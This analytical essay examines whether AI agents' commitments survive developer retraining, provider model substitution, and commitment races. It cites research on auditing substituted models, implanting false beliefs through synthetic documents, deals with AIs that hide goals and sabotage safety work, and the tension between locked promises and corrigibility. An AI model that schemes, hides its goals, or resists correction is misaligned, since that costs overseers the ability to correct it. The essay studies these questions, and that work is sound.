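A short program that holds the only password for A's moves protects B as long as nobody replaces the program. A's developer, a hosting company or an intruder can usually replace it without A's agreement. B may have proved that A would only install versions that keep the promise, but the proof doesn't cover a developer's decision to retrain A, because A doesn't make that decision.

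When a developer can retrain agent A, the developer and A have separate interests. A may follow a stable decision rule that favours keeping its promise to B, and may refuse to install any successor that would break it. But if the developer would profit from a breach, B still needs to know what would stop the developer from retraining A to break the promise.

### A promise made on Monday and due on Friday

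Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent, A. On Monday A agrees to buy computer time from B on Friday for $100,000. B examines A, correctly concludes that A, as it stands, would pay, and turns away another buyer. By Wednesday the market price has dropped to $70,000. On Thursday the company retrains A on examples in which the agent always takes the lowest price, and on Friday A buys elsewhere.

B was right that the agent it examined would have paid, and A didn't choose to become a defector. The outcome depended on the company, which saved $30,000 on the purchase by retraining A. If the retraining cost $5,000 and the company loses $15,000 of business from sellers who hear what happened, it still comes out $10,000 ahead.

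B's most obvious protection is to have the company sign the contract. The company then owes the money whatever its software does, so B hardly needs to read the code. But this only works if B knows who the company is and can take it to court, and disclosed code was supposed to help parties who can't rely on courts.

The company could cause a breach without meaning to. It might retrain A on Thursday to handle invoices better, without knowing about the deal, and weaken A's tendency to honour old prices.

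Let s be the chance that A would break the promise on its own, d the chance that its developer would retrain it to do so, and i the chance that an intruder would. If these are independent, A keeps the promise with probability (1 − s)(1 − d)(1 − i). With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used so far, B should accept only if this probability is at least one half. If A is perfectly stable (s = 0) but d = 0.4 and i = 0.2, the probability is 0.48, and B should refuse. If A is less stable (s = 0.2) but d = 0.1 and i = 0.05, the probability is about 0.68, and B should accept. An unreliable developer can make a perfectly stable agent a worse partner than a somewhat unstable one.

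### Checking which model is running

B often can't see A's weights, only the answers sent over the internet. Whoever runs the service may have an ordinary commercial reason to switch to a model that costs less to run, since customers can't see the difference directly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem of trust between customers and sellers. Research on this problem also shows how well B could detect a replacement.

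*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early statistical test of whether a service is running the model it claims to run. An auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to an authentic copy of the model, then counts how often two answers to a prompt have the same character in the same position. If one model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers within a set. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across changes such as storing the weights less precisely. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

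B can also use the service's own earlier answers as the comparison set. For example, B could save A's answers on Monday and compare them with new ones on Friday, without needing an authentic copy.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of well-known models. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three popular ones, each on eight models. They checked each model's identity by comparing its answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Of the 24 versions tested, 11 failed this check and another three deviated substantially from the official model. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5, for example, most resembled GLM-4, a small model that anyone can download.

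In cases where the researchers knew the right answer, the check wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest services and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. At that rate, error would explain about one of the 11 failures. A match with another model is only evidence of a substitution and does not show the seller's intent. The three services were chosen for their popularity and do not represent the whole market.

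All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the check, resembling the genuine model more than any other, but they answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. An agent can therefore appear to B to be the right model and still behave very differently on the task that matters. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a service that passes on one day may not run the same model later.

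#### Honest changes that look like substitutions

A test can also fail by accusing honest services. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that asks questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model tends to repeat its own distinctive mistakes. The method caught all 155 substitutions the researchers tried and accepted all 16 genuine models. In later tests, it was much less reliable when a provider changed the model's settings.

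Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report these tests in *CertClaim*, a paper on coding agents, which read, edit and run programs for developers. A provider may legitimately switch a model's step-by-step reasoning on or off, or add standing instructions called a system prompt. *CertClaim* applies six existing tests to one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine permitted configurations. Under one standard reasoning setting, *KBF* wrongly flagged the honest service in 67.5 per cent of audits. With reasoning switched off, three other tests rejected the service in every audit, including Gao and colleagues' test and the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which compares a service with an authentic copy on the auditor's own machine.

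When Lu and colleagues compared their own measurements of agent behaviour with a single standard configuration, the rate of false accusations rose from 23.7 to 37 per cent as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four. The rate rose because a larger sample makes even innocent differences easier to detect.

Their solution is to make the permitted configurations part of the seller's claim:

1. The auditor lists the configurations the provider may use and runs the genuine model on coding tasks in each.
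2. The auditor gives the service similar tasks and records several kinds of evidence, such as the order in which it edits and tests code, along with answers to separate questions.
3. For each configuration, the auditor asks whether the genuine model could plausibly have produced all the evidence.
4. The auditor rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains everything.

The fourth step prevents a substitute from passing by matching one configuration in its coding style and another in its answers. In experiments with 44 models, the method kept false accusations within its 5 per cent limit, allowing for sampling error, in all 18 settings. At a threshold that accused 1 per cent of honest services, it caught an average of 97 per cent of substitutes. It did worst on blends, which average the weights of two models. Mixing the open model Devstral with a small share of its predecessor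 changed the agent's behaviour less than some permitted settings did.

These results weaken a conclusion from the year before. The revised version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* called software-only checks "fundamentally unreliable" and recommended hardware attestation, which shifts trust to the chip and its owner. Lu and colleagues show that outside tests can work well if the auditor knows which settings to allow. But a provider that recognizes an audit may still treat the auditor differently from other customers.

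Even a perfect test of this kind would not show B whether the promise is safe. A service counts as honest under the test if the provider changes only the system prompt, to another on the permitted list, because the model is still the same. But a system prompt telling A to ignore earlier agreements could make A break the deal even though its weights are unchanged. B would have to approve the possible prompts and test the promise under each.

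The method also needs a genuine model for comparison. If the weights are not public, the auditor uses the developer's own service as the reference. The test can then expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that has retrained the original. The company in the Monday example would pass, because its new version of A would also be the reference. B could instead use answers saved on Monday, but then a harmless change of settings might look like a breach.

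### What further training does to a disposition

Retraining a model for one purpose can change it elsewhere. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code and then tested how it continued passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples, or 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time. The company that retrains A to handle invoices therefore can't assume that the rest of A's behavior will stay the same.

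A model whose wording has detectably changed may still keep its promise to pay B on Friday. B is in more danger if the model has lost the promise but its wording hasn't detectably changed. Lu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.5-27B that had lost its trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and its behaviour on coding tasks was hardly distinguishable from the original's. Gao and colleagues' test did worse than chance at telling the two apart, even after recalibration for all the permitted settings. The full CertClaim method separated them reliably because it also used questions that reveal more about the weights.

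A developer could also change A's beliefs without changing its disposition. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, an online analysis of possible deals with AI systems, notes that developers can implant plausible false beliefs fairly well by training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents. This seems to work at least as well on larger models. If the documents said that B had already broken the agreement, A might refuse to pay while still following the decision rule B had verified.

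The most relevant evidence for B would come from testing whether A keeps the promise after each round of training. If A keeps it in 300 independent trials, B can be about 95 per cent confident that A would break it in fewer than 1 per cent of situations like those in the trials. Further training makes that result out of date. B therefore also needs a promise from the developer, since only the developer can commit to announcing every retraining and allowing a new test before the deal falls due.

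### When the developer is the other party

A developer that makes a deal with its own AI system can also retrain that system. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes offering such deals to AIs that hide unintended goals but are too weak to have much chance of seizing power. The AI would show how its goals differ from the intended ones, stop sabotaging safety research and report security weaknesses it knows about. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. A third party would hold most of the money in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

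The developer's power to retrain the AI is both useful and dangerous here. By default, an AI that agrees to a deal in one conversation won't remember it in the next. The developer could put a summary at the start of every later conversation, but Redwood Research thinks that training the AI on documents about the deal would probably work best. The AI would then rely on the developer's training to know what it had promised. The same developer could train it to forget the payment, or to stop wanting what it was owed, something few human debtors could do to a creditor.

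Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, describes the legal side of this imbalance in Filan's interview *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. People can already make an agreement with an AI, but if they later break it, the AI has no recourse. If an owner empties an AI's digital wallet, the law by default treats the money as the owner's. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue.

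In Salib's account, the threat of a lawsuit deters a breach just as the fine does in the four-step game. This works for ordinary trade, such as an AI doing medical research in exchange for computing time, but not for a promise by people and AIs not to destroy each other, because there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib instead expects the prospect of many small trades to give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

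#### Promises that outlive the people who made them

A developer can also change without altering any code. Staff leave, managers revise policies, and a government may overrule the company. The 2026 essay on verifying promises gives the example of an AI that accepts tight restrictions because its developers say they are temporary. The people who made the promise change jobs every couple of years, and their successors have no particular reason to honour it. The AI therefore asks for a program it can read that specifies exactly when each restriction should end and raises a public alarm if those conditions are met but the restriction remains.

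Such a program is the institution's disclosed code. The alarm makes a broken promise visible, but people still have to run the program and act on its result. The essay adds that an agreement one employee can overturn differs greatly from one that only several heads of state acting together could overturn. The AI would have to find out how many people must agree before the institution can change course.

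Some promises exceed the developer's authority from the start. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that people alive today can't commit the resources of future generations, and that an outside research group may be unable to give an AI what it wants without the developer's help. The developer could also train its AI to refuse other people's offers. One reader objected that a technology company has no political or moral authority to negotiate on humanity's behalf, a point accepted in the reply.

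Doubt about payment also makes deals more expensive. Suppose an AI would accept a guaranteed payment of 10 but thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that the developer will keep its promise. If the AI cares only about the average outcome, it will ask for 40. A developer willing to pay at most 30 will refuse, although with a reliable promise it could have paid 10 and gained 20. An immediate, irreversible payment might raise the AI's confidence to 90 per cent and lower the price to about 11. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours quick, irreversible payments for this reason.

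The same analysis recommends buying things that people can check immediately, because the AI may change too. If the AI reveals an act of sabotage, later retraining can't undo the disclosure, whereas a promise to behave well for ten years depends on every later version of the AI. It may even be unclear who made the promise. *Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs*, which proposes institutions to support such deals, suggests that a current language model may be better understood as a system that can run several personas than as one agent with stable preferences. A persona that accepts an offer in one conversation might never appear in the conversation where the deal falls due.

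### What could hold the developer to its word

According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, much of the debate about such deals still takes place at conference dinners and in online comment threads. Some of the mechanisms these deals need already exist, though mostly for agreements between people.

| Arrangement | What exists today | Who could still undo it |
|---|---|---|
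| Legal contract | People and companies can enforce one, but an AI cannot do so itself | The AI's owner |
| Published promise | Any developer can make one | The developer's later managers |
| Escrow | People use it with one another; an AI would need human representatives | The trustees, a court or a government |
| Custody of weights | Developers can store their own old models | Whoever controls the stored copy |

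A legal contract would be the strongest of these if somebody other than the AI could enforce it. Redwood Research therefore proposes that the foundation's trustees make contracts on the AI's behalf. The AI would then have to trust the foundation more than it trusts the developer. The law was not designed for this, so it might be difficult to bind the trustees to the AI's interests, and the founders would need to choose trustees who cared about the task.

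*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies less on courts. The AI would choose people, perhaps from a list of 16 prominent AI researchers, whom it trusts to keep a promise that no court would enforce. Retraining the AI would not release these people from their promise. But they would need enough money or influence to keep it, and the AI would have to judge their character from information that its developer may have selected.

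A published promise is easier to arrange, and its strength depends on the developer's reputation. *Agenda* suggests, for example, that a developer could promise never to use a fake negotiation as a trap. If the developer keeps its word for years, later models may learn about this record from their training data. The record gives the developer a reason to honour a deal, as long as its reputation is worth more than what it would gain by breaking the deal. *Agenda* also alludes to non-profit organizations that have restructured to escape commitments that became inconvenient.

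Escrow removes the money from the developer's control, so new managers can't just decide to keep it. But it is hard to decide when to release it. Redwood Research would wait until better tools can reveal what the AI was trying to do, which might take many years. The trustees would have to honor the agreement throughout, and the AI would have to value a payment that might arrive long after its developer had stopped using it.

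Judging the AI's motives later would be much easier if its weights still existed. Salib recalls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announcing that the company would put GPT-4 on a hard drive for future historians. But OpenAI would hold that copy and could still delete or alter it. An independent custodian could keep the weights as they were on the day of the agreement and compare them with the version in use. It could also run the old version to see what it would have done.

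A stored copy would not have helped B on Friday, however, because the company was running a different version. To make the promise binding, the custodian would need to control the payment itself and accept instructions only from the Monday version of A. The company could then retrain its own copy without affecting the deal. But it would lose the ability to correct a mistake in the Monday version before the money left its account, which matters to people who want AI systems to remain correctable. Each additional copy of the weights also increases the risk of theft.

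## Whether a commitment should survive modification at all

Anything that makes disclosed code binding stops the company from cheating B, but it also stops the company from correcting a mistake in A. It is therefore reasonable to ask how permanent the parties should want the code to be.

### The case for permanence

A promise that A can withdraw after B has acted is worth little to B. Suppose A, the purchasing agent, promises on Monday to buy computer time from B for $100,000, and the market price on Friday is equally likely to be $70,000 or $130,000. If A can cancel, it will buy from B when the price has risen and elsewhere when it has fallen, leaving B to sell at $70,000. B then gets $85,000 on average, so it would do better to accept $95,000 from another buyer on Monday. If A can't cancel, B gets $100,000 either way.

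Withdrawal does more damage when B's own act can't be undone. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 2 could show inspectors how strong its army is, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 won't risk a sneak attack while it has to guess between them. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such parties can reach an efficient settlement if each can make its disclosures and its moves depend on the other's commitment device. Country 2 then reveals its weak point only if Country 1 has committed not to exploit it. If Country 1 could rewrite that commitment after the inspection, it would attack, so Country 2 would keep the inspectors out.

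Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of two great powers with equal chances of gaining a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power values every doubling of its resources equally, this gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a promise of 5,000 each. Once one power has won, however, it would rather take everything, so the promise is useful only if it still holds then.

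### The race to commit first

Preventing any change to a commitment protects unfair demands as well as fair promises. Dai noticed this in a discussion of how agents could cooperate by proving their source code to each other. If an agent can prove its code to another agent that cannot credibly deny receiving the proof, the first agent should rewrite itself to insist on terms that favour it before proving anything.

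For example, A and B have 10 units to divide, and both get nothing unless they agree. A rewrites itself to refuse anything less than 9 and proves this to B. B now gets 1 by agreeing or 0 by refusing. If B takes the better option, A gets 9 because it committed first.

Dai concluded that fair cooperation depends on how the proof works, and described two trustworthy devices:

- A one-sided device takes a text from the prover and passes it to the receiver. It adds a 1 if the text is the prover's source code and a 0 if it isn't.
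- A consensual device takes a text from each party. It sends both of them a 1 if the two texts are identical and match the prover's source code, and a 0 otherwise.

With the consensual device, B enters the text of a program that divides the units equally. If A enters the same text and is running that program, both receive a 1 and then get 5 each. If A has rewritten itself to demand 9, B receives a 0, which doesn't reveal what A is running. A can still announce that it will refuse anything less than 9, but B can't tell whether this is true.

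Let b be B's estimate of the chance that A can't back down, and suppose that A would settle for 5 if it were bluffing. B expects 5(1 − b) if it insists on an equal split and 1 if it gives in, so it should insist unless b is above 80 per cent. As long as B insists, A does better by running the fair program.

It may be hard to make real locks depend on B's consent. Remote attestation normally needs a fresh number from the verifier, B, who could decline to send one. But A could instead use a recent number that anyone can look up, and a smart contract is public whether or not B consents.

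Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the danger more generally. In the post, agents that choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, threaten anyone likely to give in and themselves give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns of the other's commitment, even if it hasn't had time to think.

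If both drivers in a game of Chicken throw out their steering wheels, they crash. Kokotajlo thinks that well-meant commitments could end the same way. Two AI systems might each rewrite themselves to punish bullies, but define bullying by different standards of fairness. One might use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

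Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 66⅔ and B 33⅓, because each then gets two-thirds of its maximum. If A has irrevocably committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 116⅔ units, and each has bound itself to punish the other.

One objection is that capable agents would foresee this danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the agents would all benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing before the others. They may therefore commit before they know enough to recognize the danger.

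#### Refusing to reward the first mover

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that a sensible agent would make such demands unprofitable. If A demands 6 of the 10 units when 5 would be fair, B agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so A expects slightly less than 5. If A demands 9, B agrees with a probability slightly below 5/9. A then gains nothing from an unfair demand, however early it commits. If A demands 9 anyway, B expects about 0.56 units under this policy, instead of the 1 it would get by always giving in.

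The discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* includes an objection to a similar proposal. A may have committed while expecting B to follow some other policy, in which case B's refusal comes too late to deter A. Parfit described such a case in 1984. Two people share an island, and one enslaves the other by having a bomb and always carrying out threats. The slave wins freedom by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then the bomb's owner briefly forgets this and makes a threat over a coconut. The slave ignores it, and the owner blows them both up. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it by ignoring the last threat.

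#### Making a clash less costly

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have looked for ways to limit the damage when commitments conflict. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

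Suppose each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot. A renegotiation program keeps this demand as its default but first checks what would happen if both programs followed their defaults. If the defaults clash and both programs name the same improvement, such as the third slot, it accepts that improvement. Otherwise it follows its default. With the third slot, both owners get 1 instead of 0, and neither assistant has lowered its opening demand.

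DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, neither player expects to lose by using a more flexible program of this kind. If both players use one, each gets at least what it would get in its least favourite efficient outcome, which is 1 here. The demand stays fixed, but the program contains an exception from the start, so nobody has to rewrite it after inspection.

The result assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and that each player is certain the other won't punish a willingness to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since said that the more flexible algorithm needs reworking, because offering the fallback unconditionally leaves it open to exploitation. Agents might also demand more once they know that a clash will harm them less.

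*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) allows agents to commit in stages. An agent might commit early to a general standard of impartiality and settle the details once it knows more. In the meantime, it could block itself from learning of the other side's commitments, so that the other side gains nothing by rushing to commit. A driver in Chicken could do this by putting on a blindfold, but the other driver may do the same, and they can still crash. Dai, who had thought about commitment races on and off since 2009, reported little progress and doubted that a good solution must exist, even in theory.

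### When both parties prefer a new deal

A commitment that neither party can break alone may still fail if they can cancel it together. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) observes that courts don't usually stop people from replacing an old contract by mutual agreement. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (Fulghieri and Nagarajan, 1992) contrasts contracts with capital investment. A firm can't easily undo building a factory, but it can renegotiate a contract as soon as that suits both sides.

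Dewatripont's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988) studies a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. Suppose that if the competitor enters, the firm can fight by keeping production high, for a payoff of 3, or make room by cutting production, for a payoff of 5. To make fighting more attractive, the firm promises its workers a bonus of 4 if it ever cuts production.

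| After the competitor enters | Firm | Workers | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm fights | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| The firm makes room and pays the full bonus | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The workers accept 1 instead, and the firm makes room | 4 | 1 | 2 |

If the contract stands, the firm will fight, so the competitor should stay out. But once the competitor has entered, the workers would get nothing from a fight, so they would rather accept 1 and release the firm, which then gets 4 instead of 3. The competitor foresees this and enters, even though the contract is public, a court would enforce it, and nobody breaks it.

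Dewatripont finds that such a contract can't deter entry if the firm and its workers have the same information, but that private information can restore some of its deterrent effect. For example, workers who don't know how much a release is worth to the firm might ask too much for it, so the firm would fight the entrant. In *Commitment without reputation*, Gerratana and Kockesen (2015) work out more generally which contracts with third parties survive renegotiation when information is unequal. Agents that can read each other's code may be less able to commit this way, because they have fewer secrets to make renegotiation difficult.

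Secret renegotiation is also a problem because the public text may no longer be the contract in force. In *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), Michael Katz found that contracts often lose their value as commitments when outsiders can't see them. The freedom to renegotiate can also hurt the contracting parties themselves, as Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (1990). An employer ties a worker's pay to results to encourage effort. Once the worker has made the effort, but before the results are in, both would gain from switching to a fixed wage that spares the worker the risk. A worker who expects this switch has less reason to make the effort.

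A defender of permanence can reply that these cases call for a commitment that can't be changed even by joint consent. The firm would then have to fight a competitor who entered by mistake, and the firm and its workers would share 3 instead of 5. Deterrence may justify that loss. Permanence is harder to justify when A's promise is to B and affects nobody else, because B can refuse any change that would leave it worse off.

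### Mistakes that a lock would preserve

Some commitments are mistakes from the start. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she could have bound herself to the threat. Forethought gives an example with lasting effects. In the 1990s the Russian government gave all citizens an equal share of vouchers for the national wealth. Most sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

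Suppose a lock raises A's payoff by 1 if the commitment is sound, as cooperation does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but lowers it by 20 if the commitment turns out to be a mistake. The lock is worth having only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 21 (about 4.8 per cent).

With an AI system, the developer may be the one who discovers the mistake. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its developers' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues expect such resistance from agents that judge changes by their current goals. A corrigible agent accepts being shut down or having its goals changed, doesn't deceive its developers, and builds only successors they can also correct.

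B wants a locked commitment that every later version of A will keep, while A's developers want every later version to accept their changes. If the developers decide to remove the commitment, A can't satisfy both. A also can't reliably tell a repair from a breach, since the company might use much the same retraining to stop A from paying fraudulent invoices as to avoid paying B's price. A corrigible agent can therefore promise only to pay unless its developers change it, so B still has to rely on the developers.

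A rule that requires human approval can itself be a mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without such approval. The AI might later want to adopt a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from what it originally cared about, but if a war between AIs had killed everyone, nobody could approve the change. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human, but somebody has to think of it before writing the rule.

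Defenders of permanence can answer that anyone able to correct a promise is also able to break it. To allow only corrections, Forethought suggests a clause that voids a deal if an agreed future AI model finds it ill-conceived, given what the parties could have known when they made it. Regret alone would not void the deal. Someone whose insured house never burns down may wish they had saved the premium, but buying the insurance was not a mistake. The parties would have to trust the model, and anyone who could influence its verdict could cancel the deal. Forethought also considers capping the stakes, for example at 10 per cent of a person's eventual claim on future resources, so that even a terrible deal would leave most of that claim intact.

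### Designs between permanence and freedom

The parties could allow A to drop its promise if B agrees. This protects B if A or its developer wants to back out, but the agreement may fail to deter outsiders, as the firm's contract with its workers did. B can also charge for its consent. If a faulty promise would cost the company 20 and releasing A would cost B only 1, B could demand almost 20. B may also no longer exist when A needs its consent, like the staple maker that shut down after the merger. If somebody has replaced B's code, the program that gives consent may not be the one that made the deal.

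An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. Forethought suggests that the two great powers could begin with an agreement about the resources they expect to use in roughly the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years. But the balance of power may have shifted by the time an agreement expires. In the earlier example, an even split suits both powers only while neither has more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning outright. If one side's chance rises to 95 per cent, it will refuse anything less than about 6,300 of the 10,000 units. Both sides can foresee this, so they may race for a stronger position as the date approaches, and the deal may collapse early.

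A could instead remain free to change after giving notice, as some upgradeable contracts require. This works if B can still withdraw when the notice arrives. A seller who hears on Tuesday that the purchasing agent will change on Friday has time to look for another buyer, but a warning doesn't help the driver who has already taken the hitchhiker to the city. A notice period also delays urgent repairs, and announcing a security repair in advance may show intruders where the weakness is.

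A related proposal puts the delay at the beginning and makes every commitment tentative for a fixed period. Two drivers in Chicken who had both thrown out their steering wheels would discover the clash in time for one to take the commitment back. But an agent in a hurry could look for a faster way to commit elsewhere.

Finally, the parties could fix only the promised act and leave everything else open to change. A short program like the one that guarded A's password could hold the $100,000 and pay B on Friday, while the company remained free to retrain A, replace it or shut it down. This is probably the easiest design to reconcile with corrigibility, because the developers give up control only of a known sum, not of the agent. But they could not stop the payment, even if they learned on Thursday that B was a fraud. B would get no protection against anything else A might do. If B wants a broader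 promise, such as one never to help B's competitors, A could put down a deposit that it forfeits if an arbiter finds a breach, but both sides would then have to trust the arbiter.
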